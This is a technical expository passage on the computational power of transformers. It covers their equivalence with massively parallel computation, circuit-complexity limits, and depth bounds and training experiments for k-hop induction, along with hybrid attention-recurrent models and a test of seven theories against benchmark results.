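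Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, released in November 2026, concerns algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication, and does not provide this separation. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it is still unknown whether a program can count the solutions of an NP problem in polynomial time. In October 2026, *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026) still called the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture "widely-believed", and a search in December 2026 found no proof or refutation.

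### Closing the gap in the number of machines

Transformers can simulate MPC with about N machines, but MPC needs about N² machines to simulate transformers, so transformers might be strictly more powerful than MPC with N machines. Liu and colleagues, who include Sanford and Hsu, argue that this gap is probably unavoidable for standard attention. When local work is fast and memories are small, an ordinary computer can simulate a round of M machines in little more than M steps. Attention over N tokens is believed to take close to N² steps, so simulating it in a few rounds should take close to N² machines.

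Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, prove that evaluating a whole network of L layers with H heads each takes close to LHN² steps, so computing the heads together saves little. They assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that no algorithm for satisfiability does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the attention mechanism. Their approximate nearest neighbour attention (ANNA) uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which random functions assign vectors to buckets so that nearby vectors share a bucket more often than distant ones. The mechanism builds several hash tables and assigns each token's key to a bucket in every table. Each bucket stores the sum of its tokens' values and the number of tokens. For each query, the mechanism looks up the query's bucket in every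 table, adds the stored sums and divides by the total count. If the query's bucket contains the values 10 and 20 in one table and only 10 in another, the output is (10 + 20 + 10)/3 ≈ 13.3. A key that shares more buckets with the query gets more weight, and no step compares all pairs of tokens.

ANNA can still simulate MPC, because delivering a message only requires a query to match an address exactly. For a protocol with R rounds and N^ε words of memory, Liu and colleagues construct an ANNA transformer with on the order of R layers and a width only slightly above N^ε. Conversely, MPC can simulate an ANNA transformer of width N^ε using about N^(1+ε−ε′+3/c²) machines with N^ε′ words of memory each, for any ε′ above ε. The approximation factor c is the maximum distance at which a key may receive weight, divided by the distance within which it must. With c = 10 and ε′ − ε = 0.1, the exponent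 is 0.93, so a million tokens need about 380,000 machines, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10¹² for standard attention.

This theorem is tighter but covers a different architecture, and there is little evidence that ANNA works in practice. Liu and colleagues tested it only on small synthetic tasks. In one, it detected pairs among 32 numbers without error when it used eight hash tables. They had to train a softmax model and then convert it, because hashing is not differentiable. Saha and colleagues also report that faster substitutes for attention lose accuracy as models grow.

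### Unlimited local computation

Another objection concerns the computation within each machine, which MPC does not count. Consider the word problem for S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, where the task is to compute the product of N permutations. MPC solves it in few rounds. With a million permutations and room for 100 on each machine, the first round leaves 10,000 partial products, the second leaves 100 and the third leaves one. With memory N^δ, the number of rounds is about 1/δ, which does not depend on N, so the simulation theorem gives a transformer of constant depth.

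Circuit theory leads to the opposite conclusion. If the MLPs are ordinary networks of constant depth, a constant-depth transformer with about log N bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits whose gates test whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. David Barrington proved that the word problem for S₅ is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so it lies in TC⁰ only if the two classes are equal. Most researchers believe they are not, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) treats this as a conjecture.

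The two results do not contradict each other because they concern different models. In the MPC construction, an MLP has to multiply N^δ permutations at once. This is the same word problem on a shorter list, and an MLP of constant depth and polynomial size cannot solve it either unless TC⁰ = NC¹. The construction moves the depth from the attention layers into the MLPs, where the theory does not count it. For this reason, Altabaa and colleagues include bounded computation at each position among the features that a theory of transformers must capture.

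Liu and colleagues reply that an equivalence with MPC needs this assumption, because MPC allows arbitrary local computation. They add that many MPC algorithms have local steps simple enough for a small MLP. This is a fair defence for protocols like pointer doubling, where a machine only forwards names. It does not cover S₅, whose local step is simple to program but still requires depth. The impossibility results hold with or without the assumption.

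Limiting local work can also lead to stronger impossibility results. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) proves such results for CONGEST, the distributed model that corresponds to GNNs. One problem it studies is deciding whether repeatedly deleting nodes with at most two neighbours eventually removes the whole graph. If each of the n nodes has at most about n^δ parallel time per round, this takes at least about n^(1−ε) rounds for any ε above δ, assuming that parallel computers cannot greatly speed up the evaluation of general circuits. For MPC to match circuit theory on S₅, the limit on local work would have to be much stricter. If each machine could run only a constant-depth threshold circuit per round, any computation with a constant number of rounds would stay within TC⁰.

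## Chains of lookups: logarithmic depth in theory and in trained models

In the same 2024 paper, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky apply the doubling trick behind the connectivity results to a string task that seems to require sequential steps. This simple task lets them compare transformers with other networks and check whether training finds the solutions that the theory describes.

### k-hop induction

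A hop starts at one token, finds the last earlier occurrence of the same symbol and moves to the token after it. Sanford and colleagues use the string baebcabebdea as an example. Starting from the final a, the previous a is at position 6, and a b follows it at position 7, so one hop gives b. The previous b is at position 4, and a c follows it, so two hops give c. This c has no earlier occurrence, so three hops give no answer. In k-hop induction, the network must output, for every position, the symbol reached after k hops, or a null symbol if a hop finds no earlier occurrence.

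Trained language models contain circuits for a single hop, which researchers at Anthropic named "induction heads" in 2021. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head retrieves "Lovelace". Making several hops resembles answering a question that requires linking facts. Sanford and colleagues give the example of a text in which John's mother is Helen and Helen is a doctor, followed by a question about the profession of John's mother.

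The transformer that solves the task has one head per layer and works as follows.

1. In the first layer, each token copies the symbol of the token before it.
2. In the second layer, each token finds the latest token whose predecessor has the same symbol as itself. It now has a pointer to the destination of one hop.
3. In each later layer, each token goes to its current destination and reads the pointer stored there. The pointers cover two hops after the third layer, four after the fourth and eight after the fifth.

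In the example, the second layer gives position 12 a pointer to position 7, and position 7 a pointer to position 5. In the third layer, position 12 reads the pointer at position 7 and gets a pointer to position 5, two hops away. Every position builds such pointers at the same time, including positions that the chain from the last position never visits.

The embedding dimension stays constant because a head can place the N positions on a circle, as in pair detection, and find any of them with two coordinates. Neighbouring positions score only about 1/N² lower than the correct one, so the head needs about log N bits of precision. For the second layer, each symbol gets its own arc of the circle, with the positions in order along it. The closest match is then the latest token with the right predecessor.

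The theorem gives the depth as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, but the published proof doesn't quite establish this when k is not a power of two. For k = 3, it uses three layers, but its steps produce the result of two hops. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down fixes the problem. Each token keeps two pointers, for u and u + 1 hops, starting with u = 0 after the second layer. If it reads both pointers at its first destination, it gets the pointers for 2u and 2u + 1 hops. If it reads them at its second, it gets those for 2u + 1 and 2u + 2. With this rounding, three hops take four layers, sixteen take six and a thousand take twelve.

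### Lower bounds on depth

If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, this depth is optimal up to a constant factor. The conjecture implies that when k grows as a power of N, up to √N, a transformer of width at most k^(1−ε) needs depth at least order log k.

The proof turns a graph with k edges into a string. An edge between u and v becomes the tokens ⋆ u † v u † v ⋆ and a blank. A hop from a later u lands on the second †, and the next hop lands on the first v. Two hops from a later v lead to u in the same way through the stars, so two hops cross one edge. The string repeats the list of edges k/2 times so that the walk always finds an earlier copy of the next edge. k hops from node 1 cross k/2 edges. They end at node 1 if the graph is two cycles of k/2 nodes each, and at the opposite node if it is one cycle of k nodes. The repetition makes the string about 4.5k² tokens long, so k can't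 exceed about √N.

The lower bound for a single layer doesn't depend on a conjecture. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one layer can compute even one hop only if mpH is at least proportional to N. The proof encodes the Index problem as a string in which Alice's bits alternate with symbols that Bob chooses, followed by a final question mark. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third, the string is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?, and one hop from the end gives the answer, 1. Two layers can compute one hop with a single head of constant dimension in each.

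Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for several layers. It applies to decoder-only transformers, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in nearly all current language models. The task is L-sequential function composition, in which the prompt contains tables of L functions, with the largest table first and the query at the end. The network must apply the functions in sequence, and each function after the first takes the previous result and part of the query as inputs. An L-layer decoder fails if mpH is at most N^(2^(−4L)), while L + 1 layers can solve the task with a size that grows only like a power of log N.

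Doubling doesn't help a decoder here. The tokens that hold the tables come before the query, so they can't attend to it to find which entries of two functions to compose. An encoder's tokens attend in both directions, so it can use doubling and needs only about log L layers. In k-hop induction, each pointer depends only on earlier tokens, so doubling works in a decoder too. The theorem therefore doesn't replace the conditional bound for that task.

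Restricting the theorem to decoders also lets the proof avoid the obstacle Hahn pointed out in 2019. Chen and colleagues show that a similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. But their own bound becomes very small as layers are added. For two layers and a million tokens, N^(1/256) is about 1.06, so the theorem rules out no network of realistic size. It matters because it proves that, for every constant L, one more layer can replace a width that grows as a power of N.

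### Recurrent networks and cheaper attention

Other designs can't use the doubling trick efficiently. The proofs rely on pointer chasing, a communication problem with k players. Each player holds one table, and the players must follow a chain that starts at a known entry of player 1's table, continues in player 2's and ends in player k's. In each round, they speak in the order k, …, 2, 1. When player 1 announces the first step, player 2 has already spoken and must wait for the next round, so each round advances the chain by one step unless the players send large parts of their tables. Sepehr Assadi and Vishvajeet N proved in 2021 that the players need either k rounds or messages of order q/k⁵ bits, where q is the number of entries per table.

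To turn this into k-hop induction, Sanford and colleagues divide the string into k blocks, one for each player, with player k's block first. Each block lists every entry of the table followed by the entry it points to. Starting from the end of the string, the first hop lands in player 1's block, the second in player 2's, and so on.

A recurrent network reads the string in the opposite direction. Each layer corresponds to one round, and the message from one player to the next is the layer's memory at the boundary between their blocks. The network therefore needs at least k layers or a memory of order N/k⁶ bits. The bound also applies to Mamba, a newer architecture that trains in parallel but generates text as a recurrent network.

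This bound is useful only for short chains. For a million tokens, N/k⁶ is about 1,400 when k = 3 and 1 when k = 10. The bound also depends on the reading order. A network that read the string from right to left could follow the chain from the last token by storing two symbols and a count. A recurrent network reading from left to right has to select what to store before it reads the input that determines what it will need, as in sparse averaging.

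Performer and similar designs approximate softmax attention to avoid comparing all pairs of tokens. They give each key m′ features, sum the products of features and values once, and use that sum for every query. Each player can then summarise a block in about mm′pH bits, so the network needs k layers or a summary of order N/k⁶ bits. Softmax attention has no such short summary because every query weights the tokens in the block differently.

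In a Longformer, each token attends only to its neighbours within a window and to a set of global tokens spread evenly through the text. The players therefore need to share only the global tokens and those near the edges of their blocks. For small k and a small width, this means a Longformer with fewer than k layers needs a window or a number of global tokens nearly proportional to N, which removes most of the savings. These bounds don't cover approximate nearest neighbour attention, which can still simulate MPC.

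A one-layer transformer can make up for missing depth with a chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that it writes and then reads. The players in the pointer-chasing game can simulate each written token in one round, since they only need to combine their shares of the attention for a single query. For k hops, the model needs at least k written tokens or mpH of order N/k⁶, and Sanford and colleagues state that a number of tokens proportional to k is also enough. One layer thus needs about 1,000 written tokens to follow a chain of 1,000 hops, which twelve layers can follow without any. The paper leaves open how models with several layers and a chain of thought compare. Chen and colleagues show that one layer with L written steps can solve function composition problems that L layers without written steps cannot.

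### Hybrid models

Despite such results, some model designers combine attention with recurrence. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as complementary: attention is good at recall, while some recurrent layers can track a state through a long series of updates, as the word problem for S₅ requires. The paper gives the example of a program that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. A model with both kinds of layer can represent this task. A recurrent network alone cannot store the list in its limited memory, and, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track the swaps.

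Olmo Hybrid has seven billion parameters and places one attention layer after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. The researchers compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer in which three quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method to extend their context.

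Merrill and colleagues argue that an architecture should be able to represent as many natural problems as possible while remaining easy to train at scale. The benchmark results support the hybrid but don't show that its expressivity caused the gains. Their main example of a task that needs both kinds of layer is evaluating code, but the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the first stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after the second. They also argue on theoretical grounds that greater expressivity should make training more efficient even on unrelated tasks.

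### Training on k-hop induction

Sanford and colleagues also tested whether training finds the doubling solution. They trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of about 100 tokens over four symbols. The first token gave k, drawn at random from 0 to 16, and the model had to predict the answer at every position.

The two-layer model learned one hop but had an error rate of at least 10 per cent on longer chains. Three layers were enough for two hops, four layers for four hops, five for eight and six for all sixteen. The paper presents this as a match for ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops, but by that formula four layers should manage seven hops. The results fit the corrected formula, which rounds the logarithm up. Doubling the embedding dimension and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but required many more parameters.

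The attention patterns also resembled the construction. In a six-layer model working on sixteen hops, one head in the first layer attended to the previous token and one in the second attended to the destination of one hop. Heads in the next four layers attended to the destinations of one, two, three and eight hops, while the construction uses one, two, four and eight. These details come from one model and one input, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they averaged over many inputs for a four-layer model working on four hops.

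These networks had an embedding dimension of 128, which exceeded the input length, so they were too large for the theory's lower bounds to apply. The chains were also fairly local, because with four symbols and no immediate repeats, a hop moves back only three positions on average. The experiment is better evidence about which solution training tends to find than about what shallower networks can represent.

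In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reported much worse results on the same task. Their four-layer transformers learned one hop at every length up to 256. They learned two hops only for strings of eight tokens and never learned three, although four layers are enough to represent three hops. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Sanford and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
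| Layers | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| Embedding dimension | 128 or 256 | 256 |
| Values of k | one model for 0 to 16 | a separate model for each of 1, 2 and 3 |
| Scored positions | all | last only |
| Training | 100,000 steps of 32 strings | 2,048 steps of 256 strings |
| Distinct strings | 3.2 million in the main runs | at most 65,536 |

The 2024 models were trained on roughly 320 million answers, about 600 times as many as the 2026 models. The number of distinct strings probably matters less, because the 2024 models came close to their full accuracy even when trained on a fixed set of at most 3,000. Mixing values of k may also have helped. A model trained on one and two hops learns the pointers it needs for longer chains, whereas a model trained only on the final answers for three hops gets little guidance until it has nearly the whole chain right.

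Another task in the 2026 study supports this explanation. Small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a given edge appears in a list when they received feedback only on the final answer. They succeeded at nearly every size when the researchers put the question before the list and gave feedback on each edge. Neither team has varied these factors one at a time for k-hop induction, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The failures concern learning and don't contradict the theorem.

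### A test of seven theories

k-hop induction was one part of a larger comparison. Altabaa and colleagues derived predictions from seven theories of transformers for up to 19 tasks, including parity, bracket matching, addition and graph problems. The theory based on MPC counts a task as easy if a constant number of rounds is enough. Its predictions agreed with the results on 10 of 19 tasks when the test inputs had the same length as the training inputs, and on 8 of 16 when they were longer. For language models with reasoning turned off, it agreed on 4 of 17.

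Most of the MPC theory's errors came from tasks it classed as easy. It predicted success on 17 of the 19 tasks, and the small transformers learned eight of these. It predicted failure only on the two reachability problems, and was right about both. The researchers found that, across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. This is partly because the models failed so often. Predicting failure on every task would have been right on 11 of 19 for the small transformers, one more than the MPC theory, and on 15 of 17 for language models, more than any of the seven theories.

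C-RASP, a theory that describes transformers as programs that count symbols, agreed with the results on 16 of 19 tasks at the training length, the most of any theory compared. Yet it wrongly predicts that a single hop is hard, because its version of attention can't look up a token by its content. It correctly predicted that small transformers would fail at two and three hops, but its explanation can't be right, because those transformers did learn to look up tokens by content.

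The language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, none of them solved even one hop on strings of 128 symbols, although small transformers trained on the task did. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, including k-hop induction. It did not solve bracket matching, addition or one task that combines three lookups by position. This agrees with the theory that written steps can replace depth. However, the researchers turned reasoning on only for GPT-5, in a version from August 2025, and newer models may do better.
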